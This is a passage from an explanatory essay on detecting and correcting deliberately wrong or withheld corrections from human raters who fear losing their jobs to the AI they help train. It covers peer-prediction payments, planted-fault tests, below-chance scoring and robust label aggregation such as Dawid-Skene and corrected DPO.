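Hardship cases need a larger payment. If the exception is right in 90% of them, raters often agree by chance, so an honest label earns only about 0.18 units more than a reversed one, and each unit must be worth about 57 cents. Close calls also need a larger payment. If the answers were balanced but each rater recognised the right one only 60% of the time, a unit would have to be worth $2.50.

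At 20 cents a unit, an honest worker in the balanced example earns about five cents a label, and one who reverses labels loses about five. Employers usually can't take money from a worker whose total is negative. If the company adds five cents a label to avoid negative totals, the honest worker gets ten cents a label, which is what a false label was worth to the worker.

Paying for honest corrections can be expensive. In the earlier example of a sole worker training a replacement over ten months, the worker gained about $8,300 more by obstructing than by cooperating. If false labels protected the job equally well, and the worker corrected 11 cases a day, each false label would be worth about $3.60. The company would have to pay an honest worker about $8,300 in total, so it might as well offer a completion bonus. A sole expert also has no colleague who knows the answers, so the company couldn't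 compare their corrections with anyone else's.

These calculations assume that workers care only about their average pay. Many companies give a bonus to everyone above a threshold, and a worker might prefer a strategy that pays less on average but gives a better chance of the bonus. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) found that, without strong assumptions, no existing scheme gave honest raters the best chance of reaching the threshold, wherever it was set. They designed one that does this for questions with two possible answers.

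### How people respond to peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers played a game in which they visited a house at Halloween and each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears. One kind of house gave out mostly M&M's and the other mostly gummy bears, and the players didn't know which they were visiting. A player who got M&M's therefore had reason to think the others had too. Each player then claimed to have one sweet or the other and was paid according to how their claim compared with the others'. The players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds.

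In the first version, players would average 91 cents if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of games, and everyone was honest in at most 5%. Gao and colleagues then tried a version in which identical claims paid 15 cents and honest ones averaged 50 cents. Players mostly stopped making identical claims, but no game settled on honesty. Another group got 90 cents whatever they claimed, and two-thirds told the truth in every round.

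The flat-rate players had no reason to lie, so their honesty is weak evidence of how conflicted raters would behave. They also played alone and didn't see anyone else's claims, so pay wasn't the only difference between the groups. The instructions made it clear that players could claim either sweet, whereas a support worker who marks a wrong refusal as better knows that it could hurt a customer. Still, the experiment gives a developer good reason not to use peer prediction on raters who would have been honest anyway, because it can encourage them to look for a more profitable strategy. If the developer does use it, it shouldn't show raters one another's answers after every round.

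Garcin and Faltings (2014) report more encouraging results in *Swissnoise*. On their online opinion platform, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and it could also handle questions whose answers nobody could ever check.

Few experiments have tested people who could gain from a false report. In *Paying for the Truth*, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth asked farmers in India to report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would determine cash prizes. In 2022 they and Reshmaan Hussam published a related study of small-business owners in India. People slanted their reports when these could influence who received money, but simple payments for truthful reports reduced the slanting. This is the closest evidence on conflicted raters, but neighbours who want the same prize are rivals, while the members of a support team may all want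 the same false answer.

### Shared stakes and knowledge nobody asks for

The agreement rule suits a rater who has a conflict of interest but whose colleagues are honest and know the same things. A developer is more likely to get an honest comparison if it compares a threatened worker with people who have less to lose, such as former staff or a team in another country that isn't facing cuts. If the developer can plant errors whose corrections it already knows, Yin and colleagues' bonus is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty. But the bonus has to outweigh both the effort of correcting accurately and the worker's stake in keeping the job, and a worker who can spot the planted errors could correct those and mislabel everything else.

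The company has to pay more for honest labels if some colleagues also reverse theirs. If a quarter of the refund team does so, an honest label earns only 0.245 units more than a reversed one on average, so the company has to double the value of a unit to about 41 cents. If half the team does, workers have no financial reason to be honest, however much a unit is worth. If all but one worker reverse their labels, the one who stays honest pays a fine. The workers don't have to make an agreement, because each needs only to expect that most of the others will reverse their labels to protect their jobs.

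Withheld knowledge is a problem even when a worker's colleagues are honest. A worker who grants the exception but leaves the box for reasons empty has still given the right label and collects the full payment. The company could ask directly whether an unwritten practice applied, but if only two of the 20 workers know how the company treats bereaved customers, an expert who answers "yes" will disagree with nearly everyone. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states that always giving the same answer pays at least as well as honesty whenever the report used for comparison is unrelated to what the rater knows.

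The Bayesian truth serum can reward rare knowledge because it favors answers that are more common than people predicted. If the two experts on a team of 20 answer "yes" and the team had predicted that 2% would, the actual share is 10%, five times the prediction. Each "yes" then earns the logarithm of five, or about 1.6 units, while each "no" loses about 0.1. But the original method assumes a large group, and in a team of 20 an expert's pay could depend heavily on whether the other expert spoke up. If both want to stay hard to replace, they can both answer "no". The company also has to know enough about the practice to ask about it, and only those two experts could tell it what to ask.

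## Testing for withheld and deliberately wrong corrections

A company that can't pay workers enough to outweigh their stake in keeping their jobs can still check whether that stake affects their corrections. It would normally start with cases whose answers it already knows, then bring in people who have no such stake. It would look for suspicious patterns last because they are the easiest evidence to misread. These tests can show that a worker's corrections are wrong, and sometimes that the worker knew better, but they can't prove a motive.

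### Cases with known answers

Known-answer items are hidden test cases like those in Liu and colleagues' bonus experiment. The refund company could take last year's hardship cases, keep those on which several experienced people independently agree, and mix them in with the new ones. Liu and colleagues want the answers to be certain, because nobody can distinguish a careful choice from a random one on an evenly balanced case. They also want the items to match the rest of the work in format and mix of topics.

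One recommendation is to use between a few tens and a hundred test items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, developed for tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A support worker who corrects 11 cases a day would get about 15 test items among a month's 220 cases. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) used far more when collecting ratings of arguments. Test items made up at least a fifth of each person's judgments, which for the support worker would be at least 44 cases a month. A small pool of items is cheaper but becomes less useful as workers recognise and flag the ones that are repeated. In a team that sits together, everyone would soon hear about any test item that one person spotted.

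Known-answer items can't test the closest calls, because those have no certain answer. In Wu's experiment, wrong labels did the most damage on these calls. A worker could score perfectly on the test items and slant only the cases on which reasonable people disagree.

### Planted faults

Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors in drafts as the basis for a bonus, but a company can also use planted errors as a test. A draft might count the refund deadline from the day of the order instead of the day of delivery, or overlook a discharge letter. The company can plant similar errors in live customer work and in training cases, and compare how many the worker fixes in each.

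Suppose that it writes 100 faults and divides them at random. It puts 50 into drafts that the worker is about to send, and holds each reply briefly so that a missed fault never reaches a customer. It puts the other 50 into old cases that the worker corrects only to train the AI. The worker fixes 45 of the 50 faults in live work but 30 of the 50 in the training cases. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the company divides it by its standard error, using the worker's overall success rate of 75%:

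z = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = about 3.5

If the worker were equally careful in both settings, a gap this large would appear about once in 1,900 tests. The worker can evidently find such faults, so lack of skill doesn't explain the gap.

With fifty faults in each setting, the test can detect only large gaps. It would usually miss a drop from 90% to 80%, and the company would need about 200 faults in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting one. A team of 20 could reach that number if each member were given ten faults in each setting. The result would then describe the team rather than any one member, but that may be enough for the developer to decide whether it can rely on the corrections.

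The test also assumes that workers behave normally in live work. In a study by Treiman, Ho and Kool, players who had changed their behaviour to train an AI kept behaving that way after the training ended. A support worker with a similar habit would show a smaller gap.

### A comparison group without a stake

Tedium could produce the same gap. If a worker misses a fault in live work, an angry customer may come back, but nothing happens if they miss one in a case that ended last year. Many people would pay less attention to the old case even if their jobs were safe.

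The company can estimate how much of the gap comes from tedium by giving the same faults to people who know the policy but whose jobs aren't at risk, such as a team in another country. If they fix 90% of the faults in live work and 80% in training cases, tedium probably accounts for about 10 points of the worker's 30-point gap, leaving about 20 that it doesn't explain.

The remaining 20 points are less certain than the original 30. With 20 people in the comparison group, z falls to about 2.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 1.6% of tests. If the company tests all 20 members of an honest team, the chance that at least one will look that bad is roughly one in seven. The real risk is higher because some people get bored more easily than the comparison group does on average.

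Chicago's public schools faced a similar problem with teachers who altered students' answers on standardised tests. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe helping the district choose 117 classrooms to retest a few weeks later, with trained staff in charge of the answer sheets. The retest didn't count towards anything, so scores might have dropped simply because students didn't try. Jacob and Levitt therefore included, for comparison, some randomly chosen classrooms and some whose scores had risen sharply without suspicious answers.

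Reading scores in the most suspicious classrooms fell by 16.2 points, more than a typical student gains in a year. Scores fell by 2.3 points in the randomly chosen classrooms and did not fall in classrooms whose earlier gains were large but not suspicious. Lack of effort could explain only a small part of the fall in the suspicious classrooms.

### Scores worse than guessing

Psychologists who suspect that someone is feigning an impairment sometimes look for scores lower than guessing would produce. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he picked the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who was guessing would be wrong ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time,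 so he must have known the right answers.

The same reasoning applies to a worker who chooses between two replies. Someone who guesses on 40 pairs with known answers should get about 20 right and has only about a 0.8% chance of getting 12 or fewer. A score of 12 therefore suggests that the worker could tell which reply was better and chose the other one.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an anonymous contractor for several AI companies who said they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. If the contractor did each half the time, they would get about 10 of 40 pairs right. Guessing alone would produce a score that low about once in 900 tests. The contractor spoke of feeling guilty about the work, not of protecting a job, so the case is evidence that sabotage happens but not that having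 a job at stake causes it.

Low scores on refunds, unlike those on coins, can come from an honest misunderstanding. A worker who misunderstands the hardship policy and believes that refusals are right will also score far below chance. The company can reduce this risk by testing each worker on the kinds of case that they handle correctly in live work.

A careful rater can easily avoid such a score. In an earlier example, reversing 60% of the labels on hardship cases was enough to make the reward model score refusals higher. A worker who did this but was otherwise right 90% of the time would get about 17 of 40 hardship pairs right. Someone guessing would score that low or lower 21% of the time, so the worker would pass the test while doing serious damage. Comparing that 17 with the same worker's score of about 36 of 40 in live work would reveal far more.

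Many people work out what the test is for. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that laboratory tests of this kind catch 40% to 60% of people who feign an impairment and clear about 95% of those who don't. About 45% to 50% of feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers. In their own experiment, they told students to feign red-green colour blindness and warned them that tests would follow. Of the 79 who followed the instructions, 73 mixed their answers. A developer who explains below-chance scoring to its raters should expect to catch hardly anyone with it.

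They tried two ways to catch the mixers. The first was to count switches between right and wrong answers, because people who want to look random tend to switch about 60% of the time, whereas real guessers switch 50%. This worked moderately well over 100 choices, but it wouldn't help much with support workers, who don't claim to be guessing. The second was to vary how strong the colours looked, because some students adjusted their answers to how hard each choice seemed. This check caught 28% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of simulated guessers.

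Case difficulty can also help test support workers, since an honest worker should do best on the easiest cases. It is harder to explain why an honest worker would get difficult cases right and easy ones wrong. Jacob and Levitt used four measures of suspicious answers, and the one based on a similar mismatch best predicted which classrooms' scores would fall.

A concussion test uses an even easier task. Athletes can benefit from doing badly before the season, because their results after a concussion may then look little different. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion*, the software includes a task in which people adjust two circles until they look the same size. People with a concussion do this as well as healthy people, so a very poor result suggests that someone did badly on purpose. The refund company might similarly include a draft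 that offers $4,000 back on a $40 order. But *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* notes that people can also produce invalid results because they aren't engaged with the task, and a bored worker might approve the $4,000 refund.

### Patterns in ordinary corrections

A worker who recognises the test items can be careful with them, but would find it harder to disguise a pattern across hundreds of ordinary corrections. A worker who wants to protect their job would probably make more errors on tasks where automation would save the company the most money. The developer should write down which tasks those are before it looks at the errors, because otherwise it could find a pattern in almost any data.

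The test also needs to rule out difficulty as the cause of errors. Suppose hardship refunds and accident claims are equally hard to decide, but the company has promised that a person will always decide accident claims. Errors on accident claims protect nobody's job, so a worker who makes errors only on refunds is more likely to be making them because their job is at stake.

If corrections get worse the week after the company announces layoffs, workers may be withholding corrections or giving wrong ones on purpose because they have more to lose. They may also be upset, busy applying for other jobs or covering for colleagues who have left. Comparing them with a similar team that the layoffs don't affect would show whether something else changed that week, such as the software. It wouldn't show whether the decline was deliberate or caused by distress, because the other team has no reason to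 give bad corrections or be distressed.

Workers who withhold feedback might write shorter explanations, but so might workers who have already explained the same exception thirty times. Counting specific details, such as dates and documents, would be more informative than counting words, especially if some workers use AI to write. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that survey answers they suspected were AI-written were longer and more detailed than the rest.

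Real outcomes matter most for unwritten practices, because the company can't plant a fault to test for a practice it doesn't know about. Suppose reviewers approve the system's replies to bereaved customers, and those customers then complain twice as often as they did when people answered them. The workers probably knew something the system never learned, but the company can't tell from the complaints who left it out, or whether anyone could have put it into words.

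Perhaps only extreme patterns are worth following up. In Jacob and Levitt's repeat tests, classrooms in the most suspicious 1% lost 14.2 more points than those below the 90th percentile. Classrooms between the 90th and 98th percentiles lost about a third as much. A school system with thousands of classrooms can focus on the top 1%, but in a team of 20 the most suspicious worker is always in the top 5%, even if everyone is honest.

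### Why fewer than half the flags may be right

Suppose that a company has 200 raters and 10 of them degrade their feedback. Its test catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. On average, it flags

10 × 0.80 = 8 raters who degrade their feedback

190 × 0.05 = 9.5 honest raters

Only 8 of the 17.5 flags, or 46%, are correct, because honest workers outnumber dishonest ones 19 to 1 and even a 5% error rate among them produces 9.5 false flags. A flagged worker is therefore slightly more likely to be honest than guilty, though a manager who hears that the test clears 95% of honest workers might assume that a flagged worker is 95% certain to be guilty.

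The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many raters degrade their feedback. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of insurance claimants had abnormal scores on tests of effort. If that share of raters degraded their feedback, nearly all the flags would be right. The table shows this case and two other variations.

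| Raters out of 200 who degrade feedback | Share of them the test catches | Share of honest raters it flags | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 1.9 | 81% |
| 89 | 80% | 5% | 71 | 5.6 | 93% |

The second row uses roughly the accuracy that Orthey and colleagues report for below-chance tests in the laboratory.

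A second test would help the company in the first row. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 6.4 guilty raters and 0.5 honest ones will fail both, so 93% of the raters flagged twice will be guilty. The company will miss the other 3.6 guilty raters. But two tests are often wrong for the same reason. An honest rater who is exhausted may do badly on planted faults and write short explanations.

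A company rarely knows how many of its raters degrade their feedback, and they may not answer honestly if asked directly. A list experiment lets people answer without admitting anything. Some get a list of harmless statements, and others get the same list with a sensitive one added. Each person reports only how many statements are true. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people the sensitive statement applies to.

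Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with nearly 2,000 workers on Prolific. Their results suggested that 14% had used AI to help with a study, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 200 raters, the margin would be about 14 points, so the company couldn't distinguish a rate of 5% from zero.

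### Innocent causes and AI use

Bad work is common even among people with no job to protect. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to judge whether "they" was singular or plural and discarded the work of 23 of them, mainly for inattention. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. US data workers have told the Communications Workers of America about unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training, any of which could make a conscientious person's ratings worse.

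Real disagreement can look like carelessness too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 Americans classified a mixture of clear and ambiguous texts and disagreed more about the ambiguous ones. Workers may also reject good advice because they worry about how they look to others, as Almog's remote workers apparently did. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), this worry led participants to reject advice they knew was 85% accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

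A newer problem is that some raters use AI themselves. A model trained on their corrections is then partly learning from another AI, although the developer is paying for human judgement. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025, and suspected AI use in fewer than 10% of cases on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used it.

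Sehgal and colleagues avoided that problem by observing AI use directly. They matched 408 workers' donated ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. While 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study, it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The 1% figure could be too high because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because the histories left out other AI services.

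These estimates are compatible, because AI use can be common on tasks where workers are tempted to use it, such as summarising a text, and rare on others. Correcting long AI drafts is probably one of the tempting tasks. Researchers on Prolific paid for 99.6% of the submissions that involved AI. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and had used AI when the instructions prohibited it.

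A rater who uses AI can look like a saboteur. A general chatbot can apply the usual rules for refunds but not the company's unwritten practice on hardship. A support worker who pasted cases into one would give good corrections on routine refunds and bad ones on hardship cases. A worker trying to keep the hardship work from being automated would produce the same pattern.

Developers have trouble fairly identifying raters who use AI. Cox reports that several contractors who trained OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI. According to an internal document, AI detectors are unreliable and reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of AI use, but blocking it on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of answers.

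Using AI to evaluate the work may lower its quality further. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people who knew an AI would judge them produced more work, but of lower quality, than people who expected a human judge. They also used AI and other outside tools more often, but this didn't appear to explain the lower quality.

### A randomised trial of the stake

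A company could change what some raters stand to lose and see whether their corrections change, rather than look for people who hold back. It would randomly choose some raters to receive a two-year guarantee of a comparable job at the same pay, whatever the AI learned. All raters would otherwise work under the same conditions and correct the same planted faults. The company would also count how often each group explained an unwritten practice, because a worker can fix every planted fault and still withhold knowledge.

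The number of raters it needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that each person corrects 50 faults and the scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, from a combination of luck and real differences in skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.112² / 0.05² = about 79 raters

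The refund team is far too small for this. The effect might also be smaller than 5 points. If only one rater in 20 degrades their feedback, and that person's score drops by 30 points, the group's average drops by 1.5 points. Detecting that would take about 875 raters in each group. The company could roughly halve both sample sizes by scoring everyone before the lottery and adjusting for those scores, if they had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.

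If the company drew lots within a team, workers with a guarantee might hold back out of loyalty to colleagues without one, and those colleagues might resent being left out. Drawing lots for whole teams avoids this but requires more people, because colleagues' scores tend to be similar. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the company would need 1.95 times as many raters. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about eight teams in each group.

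The company can ethically give some workers more job security than they would have had, but it can't tell others that they will lose their jobs just to see how they respond. The guarantee of job security has to be real and legally binding, and the company should extend it to everyone else if it improves the corrections. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer. An outside researcher could keep the individual scores and give the company only group averages, so that nobody loses a job because of the trial's results.

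If the guaranteed group did better, the reason might be gratitude or better sleep rather than a weaker motive to hold back. This hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to offer guarantees, because the corrections improve either way. A researcher could test for the motive more directly by also comparing errors that don't protect anyone's job, such as those on the accident claims. If the guarantee reduced errors only on refunds, gratitude would be a less convincing explanation.

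If nobody will fund such a trial, researchers could run a cheaper version with online workers. They could hire people to sort messages for several weeks and tell half of them, truthfully, that an AI trained on their corrections would take over the later weeks. The others would have guaranteed work for the whole period. This could show whether people correct the AI less accurately to protect a few weeks' income, but a support worker of fifteen years has much more to lose and many more reasons to care about the customers.

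### What to do after a flag

The company should treat a flag as a reason to look again. A reviewer can first check the test items, since the answer key may be wrong on a case that several good workers miss. Someone can then ask the worker to talk through a few cases, which often reveals a misunderstanding that clearer instructions would fix. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* reports that raters were alerted each time they failed a test question, so the tests also taught them what the task required.

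If the problem continues, the company can run a different test under closer supervision, as the Chicago schools did. The schools used the original answer patterns only to choose which classrooms to retest. The retest results led to investigations of 29 classrooms, and Jacob and Levitt expected many of these to end in disciplinary action. In the meantime, a developer can give the flagged worker's corrections less weight in training, which does not harm the worker if the flag is false.

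A worker who faces discipline should get to see the evidence and answer it, with a colleague or union representative present, but this conflicts with keeping the tests secret. Under the document Cox describes, reviewers should not explain to contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. But an innocent worker can't answer a suspicion that nobody will explain. A company could show the worker the test items they failed, replace those items, and keep the rest secret. Losing a few test items is reasonable if it avoids dismissing an honest person.

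The company must also consider how its tests affect workers who aren't sabotaging the AI. Fortune (2022) describes research, including an experiment with 200 US employees, in which people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to break the rules. The researchers concluded that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring for control. If a company recorded its support workers' keystrokes to catch the few who were sabotaging the AI, it could give others a reason to do the same.

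Monitoring doesn't always backfire. *Cleaning House* found that software that monitored tipped workers reduced theft and raised productivity, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Checking the students' work improved it only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but made them less punctual whatever the penalty. Harsh penalties would be a poor choice for the refund team. Workers could protect themselves by giving the expected answer and explaining as little as possible, so they would pass more tests but teach the system less.

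Who sees the results also matters. *Article published* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes a study that asked 886 people to imagine various monitoring systems. When managers could see the data, people found the monitoring more invasive and were less willing to accept it. The refund company could announce that it uses test items and have someone outside the team's management score them. Managers would see only the team's average, and would see a worker's individual results only after that worker had failed two different tests and had a chance to explain.

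## Combining corrections from people who share an interest

Even after testing its raters, a company has to turn their conflicting corrections into one set of training labels. The simplest way is to give several people the same case and go with the majority. Better methods estimate how reliable each person is and weight their answers accordingly. These methods work well when a few raters give false answers, but badly when most raters want the same false answer, as they might in a team whose members all fear for their jobs.

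### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were writing about medical records, but the same problem arises with hardship exceptions. If the company knew the right answers, it could work out how reliable each worker was. If it knew how reliable each worker was, it could make a good estimate of the right answers. The method starts with a guess and improves both estimates in turn:

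1. Guess the right answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate how often the rater is right.
3. Work out a new probability for each answer, giving more weight to reliable raters. An answer from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five support workers judge the same large set of hardship cases, half of which should get an exception and half a refusal. Three workers are honest and right 85% of the time. The other two reverse their answers to keep the system from learning, so they are right 15% of the time. All five make their mistakes independently.

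A majority vote is right only 71% of the time, because if one honest worker makes a mistake, the two flippers can usually swing the result. But the honest workers agree with the majority in 79% of cases and the flippers in only 43%. These agreement rates are poor estimates of the workers' accuracy, but they are good enough to start separating the two groups.

| Stage | Estimated accuracy of honest workers | Estimated accuracy of flippers | Combined labels that are right |
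|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | | | 71% |
| After one round | 79% | 43% | 94% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 19% | 97% |

The table simplifies the method by treating each guess as certain, whereas Dawid and Skene use probabilities throughout. The final 97% matches what a majority vote of five honest workers would achieve. Once the company knows which workers are reliably wrong, it can learn as much from them as from workers who are reliably right.

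Suppose two honest workers choose the exception, while the third honest worker and both flippers choose the refusal. A majority vote would favour the refusal, but the weighting favours the exception. Each honest answer multiplies the odds of the chosen option by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and each flipper's answer multiplies the odds of the opposite option by the same factor. Four answers therefore count for the exception and one against, a net three, so the odds are (0.85 / 0.15)³, or about 182 to 1, in favour of the exception.

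The full method estimates each worker's error rate separately for each true answer, so it can identify a worker who is accurate when the right answer is a refusal but nearly always wrong when the right answer is an exception.

Estimating each person's reliability requires many labels from everyone and several people labelling the same case, but a support team normally has one person on each case. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to a public dataset with 227 raters and got an average reliability score of 0.646 out of 1. Some people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few cases for a stable estimate, so a manager who took those scores as a sign of sabotage would mostly be wrong.

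Targeted flipping makes the shortage of labels worse. If one case in twenty is a hardship case, a worker who is right on 85% of ordinary refunds but only 15% of hardship cases is right about 82% of the time overall. The method would give their hardship labels nearly full weight. The company can avoid this by analysing hardship cases separately, but a worker who corrects 220 cases a month sees only about 11 hardship cases.

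### When most of the raters flip

Now suppose three of the five workers flip and two are honest. The majority vote is right 29% of the time. In the first round, the flippers appear to be right 79% of the time and the honest workers 43%, so the method starts reversing the honest workers' answers. It settles on labels that are wrong 97% of the time.

The company couldn't discover this from the labels alone, because three honest workers and two flippers would have given the same answers if the right answer to every case had been reversed. The starting guess determines which explanation the method settles on. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that Dawid and Skene's procedure is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a set of estimates that no small change would improve.

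*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) found that the procedure works better if it starts from estimates based on the raters' overall pattern of agreement instead of random ones. That helps with noisy data, but a pattern of agreement can't show which side is honest. Researchers usually assume an answer. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), for example, assumes that raters are right more than half the time on average.

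Known-answer items can replace that assumption, and in this example the company needs very few because it only has to choose between one set of labels and its exact reverse. If it knows the answers to three cases and picks the set that matches at least two of them, it will choose correctly 99.8% of the time. But the flippers must not recognise those cases, or they could answer them honestly and flip the rest.

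*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, with as many as 40 saboteurs added. A maximum-likelihood method, from the same family as Dawid and Skene's, kept its accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers. The results also varied much more from run to run as saboteurs joined, so a company that ran the analysis once might get a plausible answer only by luck.

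Raters who coordinate can do damage even if they aren't always wrong. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that people's errors are independent, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that collusion can be particularly harmful because it breaks this assumption. If three of the five workers agree in a group chat to always give the same answer, they appear to confirm one another perfectly, while the two honest workers look careless because they agree in only 74.5% of cases. The same thing can happen innocently if a training session taught three people the wrong rule.

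*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a method that works even if most raters collude, as long as a manager also rates a few items. Honest raters should roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a large group. If at least a quarter of raters are honest, there can be at most four separate groups that large. The manager rates a few random items, compares those ratings with each group's, and keeps the group that matches best. The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the number of raters.

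Under Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee, each rater must provide eight times as many ratings if the share of honest raters halves. The guarantee is for large crowds, so it offers little assurance for a team of 20.

The method also relies on the manager's judgement being right on average. A manager who knows only the written refund policy might prefer the group that refuses hardship requests and discard corrections from the people who know when the company makes exceptions.

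### Correcting for a known share of flipped labels

Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair of answers, so a company can't compare how different raters judged the same pair. If it knows how often labels are wrong, it can adjust the training to account for the errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) presents such a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

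Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the labelled choice. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the stated label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose that the exception is the right answer and the model gives it a probability of 80%. The loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, for a label that favours the exception, and −ln(0.2), or 1.61, for one that favours the refusal. If 10% of labels are flipped, the corrected losses are 0.05 and 1.78. Nine labels in ten favour the exception and one favours the refusal, so the average is

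0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22

This is the loss the model would have had with a correct label. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped labels without identifying which labels were flipped.

The correction makes each label's influence vary more, so training needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Share of labels flipped | Data needed compared with correct labels |
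|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

At an error rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero and the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, where the correction is practical.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected version of DPO by training a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. A separate model scored the reviews, and the best possible score was about 1. Corrected DPO scored 0.99, as high as training on the original labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. A more cautious method, which treats every label as only probably right, scored 0.83.

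These flips were random, unlike a conflicted rater's. In the earlier example of targeted flipping, workers reversed 60% of the labels on hardship cases, which was only 3% of all labels. This reduced the share favouring the exception from 90% to 42%. If the company applies the 3% rate to every case, its corrected estimate of that share is

(0.42 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.41

The correction has moved the estimate slightly further from the truth. If the company knew that the rate on hardship cases was 60%, the same formula would give

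(0.42 − 0.60) / (1 − 1.20) = 0.90

which is exactly right. But an estimate of 55% instead of 60% would give an impossible share of 130%. The company could plant known-answer items among the hardship cases to estimate the rate, but with 50 of them the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

### Methods that look for suspicious labels

Later methods estimate which labels are wrong instead of assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each preference pair's label was flipped. They base this estimate on answer length, how predictable the text is, and how clearly the model being trained prefers one answer. If the estimated chance is above one half, training can treat the label as reversed, which the single-rate correction can't do.

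Those clues indicate how hard a pair is to judge. They might identify a tired worker who misread two long replies, but they could miss a worker who flips short, easy hardship cases to protect their job. A developer would have to add the type of case as a clue and have some reason to believe the model over the worker.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested what happens when flips follow a pattern, by selectively flipping pairs so that the labels favoured shorter answers. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a method that explicitly modelled the noise, but was designed for a different kind of error, did worse than ordinary DPO, which doesn't correct for noise at all. The paper's own method, which doesn't model the noise either, lost accuracy more gradually.

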